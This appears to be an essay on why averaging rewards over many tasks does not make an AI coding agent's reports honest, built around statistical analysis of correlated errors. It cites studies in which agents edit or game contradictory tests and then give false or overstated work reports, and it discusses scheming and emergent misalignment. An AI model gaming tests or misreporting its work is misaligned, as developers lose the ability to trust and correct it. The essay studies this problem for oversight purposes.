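# Correlated misalignment across tasks, and why averaging over many tasks does not make an AI system's reports honest

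## The averaging argument for honest reports

Developers train language models partly by reward. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Much of this work now consists of long jobs, such as repairing a program, in which the model edits files and runs commands with nobody watching and then reports what it did. Whether reward can make those reports trustworthy is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. One family of proposals relies on the averaging argument, which holds that any single report may be wrong, but the errors should cancel over hundreds or thousands of jobs, so the developer can reward or penalise the model on the total.

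A task, or episode, is one self-contained piece of work that the model earns a reward for and reports on. The report is what the model says about its own work or beliefs, separate from the work itself. The grader is the person, program or model that scores a report during training.

Misalignment is a gap between what a model pursues and what its developers want, though researchers often define it more narrowly. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 logged sessions between programmers and coding agents (models that work on software through tools). They counted a misalignment wherever a programmer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat misalignment as a preference that the designer cannot observe. In several of their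 worked examples, it is a single number, the difference between the agent's preferred action and the human's. A fixed bias of this kind matters here because it can affect every report the model makes.

According to Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, the agent's report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of 435 reports sampled from real sessions. Exaggeration was more common than outright invention. In a separate collection of 339 such claims, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing tests. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 23% of their misalignment episodes, and that share grew over time even as the overall rate of misalignment fell.

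### Honest and truthful

A report is honest if it states what the model believes, and truthful if what it states is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms formally and illustrates the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who have been right 99% of the time. When the linesmen wrongly signal offside, the referee believes them and makes a call that is honest but false.

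A developer can test whether a report is truthful by comparing it with the facts, but testing whether it is honest also requires knowing what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. This works only where researchers have some way to establish what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition where they have no way to do so.

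A developer might hope to make a model honest by rewarding true answers. This hope is reasonable if every answer gets an infallible check, because no strategy then earns the model more reward than giving its best guess. Friedl and colleagues show this for their referee. A grader that makes mistakes is a harder case. In practice, the more immediate obstacle is that developers lack the resources to check every answer.

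### A thousand coding tasks

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 coding tasks. Each task has a written specification and a set of tests, and the model earns reward when the tests pass. After each task, the developer asks the model whether it took a shortcut, meaning that it got the tests to pass in a way the specification rules out. The model answers yes or no. To verify an answer, the developer has to read the code and the log of the model's actions, which is practical for only a few dozen tasks.

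Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested something close to this. They wrote 20 small Python tasks with five tests each, one of which contradicted the specification, so no correct solution could pass them all. Five models each ran 120 episodes. The two Claude models never cheated. The other three (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro) cheated in 264 of their 360 episodes, by editing the tests or changing the solution to fit the contradictory test. Only 72 of the 264 reports clearly explained the conflict to the user, although the models recognised it in their reasoning in about 95% of those episodes, so ignorance explains little of the poor disclosure. The wording of the question also matters because, as Ozer and Nti remark, a report that all tests pass is accurate in a narrow sense even after a cheat. The developer in the example therefore asks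 directly about shortcuts.

A model that cheats less does not necessarily report more honestly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) measured an average cheating rate of about 10% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against roughly 30% for the next-best model, on a benchmark still in development. On a first skim, the flagged runs looked like false alarms because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed innocent. A closer reading showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had claimed. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but it shows how a false report can mislead even someone looking for cheating.

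Automation reduces the effort of checking reports. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the log of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the same model given only a one-line request. But the detector is another fallible grader, and it has to read every log. If the averaging argument holds, most answers need no check.

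### The argument, premise by premise

The argument below is a reconstruction of reasoning that several schemes share, not a quotation from any one author. The last three lines are strictly conclusions, but they are numbered too because the argument could fail at each of them.

1. Each report equals the truth about its task plus an error.
2. Over many tasks the errors average zero, or some amount that the developer knows and can correct for.
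3. The error on one task is unrelated to the error on any other.
4. So the pooled figure approaches the truth as the developer adds tasks.
5. So a reward, quota or penalty tied to the pooled figure hardly touches an honest model, and costs a dishonest one.
6. So honesty is the model's best policy.

Premises 1 to 4 are statistical and assume nothing about the model's goals. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, for both the model's answer and the truth, the error is −1 when the model denies a shortcut it took, +1 when it reports one it did not take, and 0 otherwise. If the model took shortcuts on 200 of the 1,000 tasks and gets one answer in twenty wrong at random, whether or not it took a shortcut, it will deny about 10 real shortcuts and report about 40 it did not take, so the developer should expect about 230 yeses. Anyone who knows the rate of wrong answers can work back from 230 to 200,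 which is why premise 2 allows for a known amount as well as zero. Chance typically moves the total by only about 7 yeses, which changes the share of yeses by 0.7 percentage points. On ten tasks, the same rate of wrong answers would typically move the share by 7 points.

Premises 5 and 6 concern incentives. Suppose the developer has outside evidence, perhaps from earlier models on similar tasks, that there will be about 200 shortcuts, and reduces the model's reward in proportion to the distance between 200 and the number of yes answers. An honest model loses a little reward because the true number of shortcuts varies. If each task has an independent one-in-five chance of a shortcut, the total will typically be within 13 or so of 200. A model that denies every shortcut is off by 200, so it loses much more.

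That is enough for premise 5, at least against flat denial, but not for premise 6. A model could answer yes on 200 tasks picked at random and match the expected total exactly, yet hide about 160 real shortcuts and invent about 160 others, giving wrong answers on about 320 tasks. Because the total constrains only the number of admissions, something else in the scheme has to give the model an incentive to admit shortcuts on the tasks where it took them.

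The most exact version of the argument supplies that extra piece, and it comes from economics. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) considers people with private preferences who face many independent copies of the same joint decision. Each participant must announce each possible preference about as often as its known probability predicts. The paper attributes its result to two insights, which match the two halves above. First, the law of large numbers brings the actual frequencies close to the predicted ones, so the rule forces participants to make few false claims. Second, participants have an incentive to be as truthful as the rule permits, because swapping two announcements gains them nothing. The second insight depends on the decision rule being efficient, meaning that no other rule would leave someone better off in expectation and nobody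 worse off. Nothing guarantees a similar condition when a developer asks a model about its shortcuts.

Other schemes use parts of the same reasoning. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) describes paying reviewers based on their agreement with a peer and on statistics that the platform estimates from everyone's reports across many tasks. With enough tasks, those estimates converge and truthful reporting becomes an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer gains by deviating alone. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses premises 2 and 3 almost explicitly, although it averages over AI models rather than tasks. In its simple model, each AI developer aims at the user's preferences and misses by independent noise, so the average of enough imperfect AI models is close to what the user wants.

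These works assume a setting in which separate copies of a decision, or separate draws of a model, are independent. The developer with 1,000 reports has less reason to assume independence, because one model wrote all of them.

### Why the argument attracts

The argument doesn't depend on access to the model's beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues defend this general approach by pointing out that an auctioneer can raise revenue without a satisfactory account of how the human brain makes choices. On this view, an incentive scheme can shape an AI system's behaviour even if its inner workings are poorly understood. If this worked for reports, a developer could get honesty without first working out how to read beliefs off a network.

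Averaging also doesn't require checking any particular report. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and completed tasks because honest self-reporting is harder to measure. They also doubt that continuous review by programmers will scale as agents take on longer jobs in the background. Of the misalignment episodes with a visible resolution, 91% required explicit pushback from the programmer. A method that became more reliable with each added task, without needing more human attention, would therefore be appealing.

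There is also decent evidence that reward shapes honesty, as the incentive half of the argument requires. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether programs were correct. A verdict of "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, while "buggy" earned a reward only if the model also produced an input on which the program failed. Comparing the expected rewards suggests that honesty should survive when the reward for a working counterexample, multiplied by the model's initial success rate at finding one, exceeds the fixed reward. Across seven conditions, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above that threshold ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything.

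*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a related effect in a model late in its reward training. The model broke an explicit promise in 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Beliefs about the grader had much less effect on an earlier version of the model.

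Yet training may not reach the policy that earns the most reward in theory. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checked reward with a lottery that rewarded the "buggy" verdict at random, at the checked reward's initial average rate. Slightly below the threshold, some checked runs recovered their honesty as the models got better at finding counterexamples, but every lottery run below the threshold collapsed. This is a worry for pooled rewards, which also do not respond to whether any one report is right.

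Even so, premises 2 and 3 are more doubtful than the rest. Premise 1 is close to a definition, premise 4 follows from the two before it, and premises 5 and 6 fail if the pooled figure is wrong, however the reward is designed. Ozer and Nti noticed that many of the partial disclosures in their experiment described the special case in neutral terms, such as a "compatibility value". Suppose the model in the example never reports that sort of fix as a shortcut, and that such fixes make up 150 of its 200 shortcuts. Ignoring slips, it will answer yes on about 50 tasks per thousand. This could be called a failure of premise 2, because nobody knows the average of the errors, or of premise 3, because the errors have a common cause. Running 10,000 tasks would produce about 500 yeses where there should be 2,000, and the developer would see the same 500 whether the model sincerely regards such fixes as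 legitimate or has learned that admitting to them lowers its reward.

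## When errors cancel and when they do not

Some mistakes average out as tasks accumulate, unlike the unreported special-case fixes. For example, a model might lose track, on one run, of which file it edited. A little algebra shows which kinds of error averaging removes, how fast, and what remains.

### Three parts of an error

Suppose the developer sets n tasks and runs each one m times, collecting a report from every run. The error in the report on run s of task t has three parts:

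error = B + b_t + e_ts

The shared error, B, is the model's average error over all the tasks the developer might have set. The task-specific error, b_t, is the model's average error on task t minus B, so it is the same each time the developer reruns that task. The sampling noise, e_ts, is the remaining error, which changes from run to run because a language model chooses its words partly at random.

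If the model makes special-case fixes on 150 of every 1,000 tasks and never reports them, B is −0.15. This shared error is an average, so it can exist without the same mistake occurring on every task. Here, 850 of the 1,000 reports are correct. On a task where the model always makes such a fix, the error is −1 every time, so b_t is −0.85. On a task where it never does, the error is 0 and b_t is +0.15.

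Because b_t is what remains after subtracting B, it averages zero over the pool of possible tasks, and e_ts averages zero over reruns for the same reason. If the developer draws tasks independently from a large pool and starts each run afresh, the three parts are uncorrelated, and so are the task-specific errors on different tasks. This holds for both yes-or-no answers and numerical scores.

Researchers who evaluate models already use two of the three parts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of each answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Neither has or needs a term for B, because both are measuring how well a particular model scores on average. A developer who collects reports wants to know what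 happened on the tasks, so the model's average departure from the truth is an error.

### What an average removes

The error of the pooled figure is the average of all nm individual errors. Averaging k uncorrelated quantities of equal variance divides the variance by k. There are n separate task-specific errors and nm separate pieces of sampling noise, but every report contains the same B, and averaging nm copies of one number gives that number back. So

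variance of the average = var(B) + var(b)/n + var(e)/(nm)

Running each task more often raises m, which shrinks only the last term. Adding tasks raises n, which shrinks the last two terms, but neither change affects var(B).

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured a close parallel among AI judges, which are models that score other models' answers. One judge may persistently rate a certain system higher than other judges do, and this partiality carries over from question to question much as B carries over from task to task. In Anand's formula, the term for this partiality does not depend on the number of questions, so adding questions does not reduce it. Reliability here means the share of variation in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, the reliability of a single judge drawn from six current models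 could not exceed 0.798, however many questions it scored. Reaching 0.8 took five judges. When judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each alone, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

Rerunning the same tasks reduces error only up to a point. In an example of Miller's, each answer is right or wrong and the questions range evenly from hopeless to trivial. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats cuts it by more than two-thirds. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that rerunning helps even less on real programming problems. They ran 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode problems, five times under each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either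 passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little random variation for reruns to average out. For the median model, unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%.

Wang's measurements seem to show the opposite because they compared pairs of models on the same questions, and much of a question's difficulty cancels when both models answer it. Run-to-run noise therefore usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. The value of a rerun thus depends on what the developer wants to estimate.

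With a fixed number of runs, spreading them over new tasks is better than repeating old ones, because nm stays the same while var(b)/n falls. The exception is when new tasks are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes the better choice on their benchmark once a new verified problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. The choice between new tasks and repetition affects only the two terms that shrink as tasks and runs are added.

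### How many tasks the average is worth

Let var(B) = 0.01, var(b) = 0.05 and var(e) = 0.04, with one run per task. The total variance is 0.10, and the cross-task correlation, rho, is the fraction of it that comes from the shared part, B, which is 0.1. This is also the ordinary correlation between the errors on any two tasks, because they have only B in common.

An ordinary training process could produce these figures. Suppose training is equally likely to yield either of two models. The first wrongly denies a shortcut on 1% of tasks, wrongly admits to one on another 1%, and is otherwise accurate. The second takes shortcuts on 20% of tasks, denies every one, and makes no other mistakes. Their average errors are 0 and −0.2, so B has a variance of 0.01. Around those averages, the errors have a variance of 0.02 for the first model and 0.16 for the second. The mean of these variances is 0.09,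 which matches the sum of var(b) and var(e). The split between those two depends on how reliably the errors recur when the developer reruns a task.

With 1,000 tasks, the variance of the average is 0.01 + 0.00005 + 0.00004 = 0.01009, so the standard error is about 0.10. A developer who assumed independence would divide the total single-task variance of 0.10 by 1,000 and get a standard error of 0.01. The developer would expect the count of yeses to be off by about 10, but it is typically off by about 100. Going to 10,000 tasks would lower the developer's estimate of the standard error to 0.003 and leave the actual standard error at about 0.10.

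The effective number of tasks expresses the same loss in a handier unit. Putting rho into the variance formula, the average over n tasks has a variance of

total variance × (1 + (n − 1) rho) / n

An average over k independent tasks would have a variance of total variance / k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives

effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (n − 1) rho)

For 1,000 tasks and a rho of 0.1, this is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 9.9. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/rho, which here is 10. The first ten tasks are worth about five independent ones, the first hundred are worth about nine, and the next nine hundred add less than one.

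Much weaker correlations also reduce the benefit of averaging when n is large. The effective number of tasks drops to half of n once (n − 1) rho reaches 1, which for 1,000 tasks happens at a rho of about 0.001. At a rho of 0.01, which would be invisible in any plot of one task's errors against another's, 1,000 tasks are equivalent to only 91 independent ones. The more tasks are pooled, the closer to independent their errors must be. This is a problem for the averaging argument, whose main attraction is that it is supposed to improve with scale.

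This also applies outside AI. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and the survey statistician Leslie Kish published the effective-number formula in 1965. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied Kish's formula to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number to only about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72% of pairs, whereas independent judges with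 the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

The judges in Kohli's experiment correspond to the tasks here, and they share a difficulty with the same sentence pair. Researchers therefore can't use the 0.39 to estimate rho for one model reporting on many tasks, and have to measure that separately. Kohli's result is a useful check on the method because the formula, as Kohli uses it, assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated, and a calculation without that assumption gave nearly the same answer, 2.16.

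### Where the average settles

The pooled error converges as tasks accumulate, even when the errors are correlated, as long as they are exchangeable. Errors are exchangeable if reordering the tasks would not change the probability of any pattern of errors, which a developer who shuffles the tasks can reasonably assume. Errors drawn independently from a single distribution are exchangeable, but correlated errors can be too.

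Bruno de Finetti's theorem says that an unlimited exchangeable sequence behaves as if chance first picked a probability distribution and then drew every item independently from it. According to *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009), he proved this for yes-or-no sequences in 1931 and extended it to sequences of any real numbers in 1937, the year of his *La prévision*. The average of such a sequence converges to the mean of whichever distribution was picked. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) gives the version for frequencies, in which the observed frequency is certain to converge but its limit is a random variable.

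*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) acknowledges that a random limit may sound weird. It explains that after the first stage, in which a distribution is drawn at random, everything works as it does for independent data, so the average converges to one definite value. Someone who has seen only a finite sample still doesn't know for certain which distribution was drawn, and so can't be sure what that value is.

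For reports, training is the first stage. It produces one of the many models that the same process might have produced, and the tasks then sample that model's behaviour. In the example, the pooled error converges to 0 if training produced the accurate model and to −0.2 if it produced the denier. It never converges to −0.1, the average across the two. Suppose the developer knows that average and corrects for it by adding 100 yeses per thousand. If each model took 200 shortcuts, the corrected count is about 300 for the accurate model and 100 for the denier. Either way it is off by about 100 per thousand, which is the standard error of 0.10.

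So premise 4 is half right. The pooled figure approaches a fixed value, but that value is the truth plus B. A developer who watches the running share of yeses will see it wobble less and less, and could easily mistake the steadiness for accuracy. In most uses of de Finetti's theorem, the statistician wants to know the limit itself, so more data helps. Here the limit is a sum, and more data can't separate the truth from B. A steady 50 yeses per thousand fits 50 shortcuts and no slant, and it fits 200 shortcuts and a slant of −0.15 equally well. An outside estimate of 200 shortcuts would settle the matter, but the reports would then add little to it. Without such an estimate, the developer has to check some reports against the truth.

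Premise 5 is also weakened. Under the earlier penalty for deviating from 200 yeses, a model that sincerely regards special-case fixes as legitimate is about 150 away. It therefore receives three-quarters of the penalty given to a model that denies everything, even though it has reported exactly what it believes.

De Finetti's theorem strictly requires a sequence that could continue forever. A developer who can always draw another task from the same pool meets this condition. A rule that forced exactly 200 yeses in every 1,000 reports would not meet it, because each yes would make the others slightly less likely.

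### Cases that are easy to confuse

A slant does no harm if the developer knows its size. If every model from a given training process under-reports by exactly 0.15, the developer can correct for this by adding 150 yeses per thousand. The slant is then a constant, so var(B) in the formula is zero. When the slant differs from one trained model to the next, the developer can correct for the average slant seen in earlier models, but the new model's departure from that average remains in the pooled figure.

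Correlation confined to similar tasks is a much milder problem than a bias shared by all of them. Suppose the 1,000 tasks come from 50 code repositories, 20 from each. Within a repository the model tends to misjudge its shortcuts in the same direction, perhaps because of an odd coding convention, but the direction in each repository is independent of the others. If this group error has a variance of 0.01, it adds 0.01/50, or 0.0002, to the variance of the average. The standard error is then 0.017, so the average is about as precise as one taken over 345 independent tasks. Adding new repositories would move the standard error towards zero, but adding tasks from the same 50 would not get it below 0.014. The correlation between the errors on two tasks picked at random falls as the number of repositories grows, whereas with an error shared by all tasks it stays at 0.1.

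The clustered standard error is a standard correction for grouped data, and Miller recommends it for benchmarks with related questions. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 points to 1.34. But it cannot help the developer with B. When the error is shared, all 1,000 tasks belong to one cluster, the model itself. Miller's formula adds up products of the deviations from the model's average, and within a single cluster these products cancel, so the formula returns a standard error of almost zero.

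A model can also be wrong in the same way every time it attempts a given task, yet wrong in unrelated directions on different tasks. On one task it might always deny taking a shortcut that it took, and on another it might always report a shortcut that it didn't take. A developer who reran either task a thousand times would get the same false report every time. But when averaged over many tasks, the false denials and false admissions cancel as well as random noise would.

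The table gives the standard error of the pooled figure when the total variance is 0.10 in every row. In the last two rows, the rest of the variance is 0.05 task-specific error and 0.04 sampling noise.

| Source of the error | 1,000 runs of one task | 100 tasks, run once | 1,000 tasks, run once | 10,000 tasks, run once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sampling noise | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
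| All task-specific | 0.316 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| A tenth shared within groups of 20 tasks | 0.245 | 0.054 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| A tenth shared by all tasks | 0.245 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The groups row assumes that the developer adds new groups as the number of tasks grows.

### Consistency on one task and correlation across tasks

Researchers measure consistency far more often than cross-task correlation, because measuring consistency only requires rerunning the same task. The two are easy to confuse because both describe a model whose mistakes are not random.

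Zhou and colleagues report that the outcomes of two runs of the same problem had a correlation of 0.744 for the median model. At that correlation, the effective-number formula makes five runs of one problem equivalent to about 1.3 independent runs. Using 0.744 as rho for a set of different problems would be a mistake, because a model can fail one problem all five times for reasons that have no bearing on the next.

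Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error on each task into bias, which persists across reruns, and variance, which doesn't. The share due to variance, which they call error-incoherence, rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions on science questions, coding tasks and safety tests. When they averaged up to 32 of the model o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

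Their bias, in the notation used here, is B + b_t. Rerunning individual tasks cannot separate the shared part, B, from the task-specific part, b_t, but how much pooling reports helps depends on the split. In the worked example, sampling noise accounts for 0.04 of the total of 0.10, so error-incoherence is 40%. It stays at 40% however the other 0.06 is divided. If all of the 0.06 is task-specific, 1,000 tasks give a standard error of 0.01. If 0.01 is shared, the standard error is 0.10. If 0.05 is shared, it is 0.22, about the same as for two tasks with independent errors.

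High error-incoherence limits rho, since the shared part of the error cannot exceed the part that persists. At 90% incoherence, rho is at most 0.1, but a rho of 0.1 is enough to make 1,000 tasks equivalent to only about ten independent ones. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers specify the training objective badly, the gap between that objective and the intended one would come to dominate the error as models improve. This bias might well be shared, because a model trained on one faulty objective could carry its effects into every task.

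### Correlation before training, bias afterwards

In the three-part model, the unreported special-case fixes could count as a failure of either premise 2 or premise 3. Before training, nobody knows which model will emerge, so B is random. It may average zero over all the models that training could produce, in which case premise 2 holds. But the errors on any two tasks contain the same B, so they are correlated and premise 3 fails. After training, B is fixed. The errors on different tasks now vary independently around B, which satisfies premise 3, but they are centered on the wrong value, so premise 2 fails unless the developer knows B.

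On 1,000 tasks, the expected squared error of the pooled figure is 0.04016 for the denier, nearly all of it the square of −0.2, and 0.00002 for the accurate model. The average of the two is 0.02009. Subtracting the known average slant of −0.1 removes 0.01 and leaves 0.01009, which matches the variance from the formula. A statistician who imagines repeating the training sees that remainder as variance due to correlated errors, while the developer with one finished model sees a fixed bias. Hägele and colleagues point out a similar difference between the textbook definitions of bias and variance, which involve retraining the model, and their own, which involve rerunning a fixed model. Much of B is therefore variance on the textbook definition, but all of it is bias on theirs.

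*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that when researchers use a single fixed model, its effect is constant and adds nothing to the variance. A conventional error bar, calculated from the spread of one model's reports, therefore leaves B out. In the example, the error bar is worst for the denier, where the developer most needs it. The denier answers no on every task, so its reports have no spread, and the error bar around its count of zero shortcuts is zero.

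The developer could instead average over several models. *Hidden Measurement Error* notes that fixed effects such as the choice of model shrink only by aggregating across designs. If k separately trained models had independent slants, var(B) would fall to var(B)/k. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* relies on that kind of independence. But models trained on similar data for similar rewards may share part of their slant. The same formula would then apply across models instead of tasks, and the shared part would again limit how much averaging can help.

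There is some evidence that AI models share errors, at least as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly available judge models were worth only 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors. *RoPoLL* (2026), with 13 judges, found average correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. At those correlations, a pool of any size is worth at most about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively. Averaging over models retrained with new random seeds removes only the part of B that depends on the seed. If the rest comes from the reward or the data, every retrained model will have it.

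A developer with one model has a harder problem still, because it cannot estimate rho from the model's unchecked reports. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) study what a cautious person should do when the correlation between sources could be anything. In their main example, a health agency has to decide whether to give a Covid treatment to patients who have either Covid or flu. It knows how often each disease causes a cough and how often each causes a fever, but not how often the two symptoms occur together. Deciding by cough alone guarantees an average payoff of 8.5, and deciding by fever alone guarantees 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. They prove that in any problem with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, relying on the single best source and ignoring the others gives the best guarantee.

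For a developer facing a single decision, such as whether to release a model that either does or doesn't hide shortcuts, that would mean learning no more from 1,000 reports than from the most informative one. The result is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the worst correlation logically possible, and a developer will usually have some grounds for ruling out the extremes. Even a rough upper limit on rho changes the answer considerably. If the developer could show that rho was no higher than 0.01, the 1,000 tasks would be as informative as at least 91 independent ones, and at 0.001 they would be as informative as about 500.

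## Whether a model's failures move together across tasks

The best-known study of how consistently AI models fail, by Hägele and colleagues, seems to support premise 3 because it found that failures on long and difficult tasks are mostly inconsistent. Other researchers have found that training a model in one kind of misconduct often produces several others, which suggests that failures on quite different tasks can share a cause. None of these studies measured the cross-task correlation of a model's reports, but together they give some idea of its size.

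### What the Hot Mess study measured

Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving like a "hot mess", with no consistent goal. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), a set of safety questions written by language models, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the repair. In most experiments, a model attempted each item at least 30 times. They calculated the bias from the model's average answer and the variance from the scatter around that average. For SWE-bench, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed and averaged these results across attempts.

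The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning. Difficulty could have explained this, since harder questions take longer to answer, so the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were much less consistent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent and perhaps less so. In a toy experiment with small networks trained to imitate an optimisation procedure, increasing network size reduced bias faster than variance. The paper concludes that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

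All of these results compare reruns of the same task. The study's summary figure, error-incoherence, is

sum of the variances on each task / sum of (squared bias + variance) on each task

Squaring the bias removes its sign, which determines whether errors on different tasks cancel. Suppose two models are each always wrong on the same 100 tasks out of 1,000 and always right on the rest. The first denies a real shortcut on all 100. The second denies a real shortcut on 50 and reports a shortcut it didn't take on the other 50. Both models have an error-incoherence of zero, but the first model's count of shortcuts is 100 too low, while the second's is correct.

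High error-incoherence doesn't guarantee that errors cancel, either. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 200 of 1,000 tasks, has a one-in-ten chance of denying each, and never reports one it didn't take. On each of those 200 tasks its average error is −0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. By this measure 90% of its error is incoherent, and a researcher who reran any one of them would see occasional, unpredictable denials. But every denial lowers the count of reported shortcuts, so the count will be about 20 too low, give or take 4, over 1,000 tasks and about 200 too low, give or take 13, over 10,000.

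Even with the signs restored, the published data could not show whether a model's failures move together across tasks, because errors on most of the tasks have no common direction. For example, choosing C instead of B on a chemistry question is neither the same mistake as choosing A instead of D on a physics question nor the opposite one. Errors in reports about shortcuts do have a common direction, since a false report either denies a shortcut the model took or admits to one it didn't take.

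### Criticisms and replies

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic imagined a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, and asked why its high incoherence should reassure anyone. One of the paper's authors replied that, except for models trained directly towards a bad goal, this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal the model pursued would vary between copies and over time. The critic's numbers are harmless for a count of shortcuts, since even if the millionth is a squared bias, it changes the count by only one in a thousand. But the same objection can matter when the bias is larger, as with the model that denies one shortcut in ten.

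The critic also argued that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, models that hide a goal of their own. The author answered that a schemer would show up as a failure dominated by bias, since it would keep reaching an outcome its developers did not want. That is true if the test includes the tasks on which it schemes. A model that answered science questions as well as it could but slanted its reports would look the same on GPQA as one that reported honestly. The author conceded that the evidence on the effect of model size was complicated, but called the link between task length and incoherence "extremely robust". The team also revised its blog post to clarify that incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes.

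In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) objected that the method measures consistency only against benchmark labels, so a model could pass every check while its outputs gradually drift away from reality in one direction. Kinne has a commercial interest in this argument, having founded a company with a patent-pending method for detecting such drift. The objection also slightly understates the study's value, because benchmark labels are usually the correct answers. Hägele and colleagues had already conceded the narrower point in their blog post, writing that measuring bias requires "well-defined targets" and that this limits what they can say about open-ended or hidden goals. The limitation is serious for reports because a researcher must know which shortcuts a model took before calculating the bias of its answers about them. The averaging argument is attractive because averaging would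 supposedly make that knowledge unnecessary.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The main evidence for a common cause comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In work first published in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It matters for premise 3 because the change in the model's answers to unrelated prompts implies that its behaviour on those prompts has something in common.

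Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a larger scale in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code, bad legal advice and wrong mathematics. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They scored each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase in misbehaviour, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average change was 0.23 for the misaligned fine-tunes and −0.02 for the controls. Deception rose most, by 0.43 on average.

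Across the 104 fine-tunes, the eight behaviours largely rose and fell together. After removing the average effect of each dataset, Domingues and colleagues found that a single component accounted for 77.5% of the remaining variation. They calculated an effective number of dimensions, which would be 1 if the behaviours were perfectly correlated and 8 if they were independent. It was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the labels.

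It would be a mistake to read 77.5% as an estimate of rho. Each behaviour score is an average over roughly 400 items, and averaging removes most of the task-specific error and sampling noise that rho counts in the total. If any two single tasks have a correlation of rho, then two averages over k tasks each have a correlation of

k rho / (1 + (k − 1) rho)

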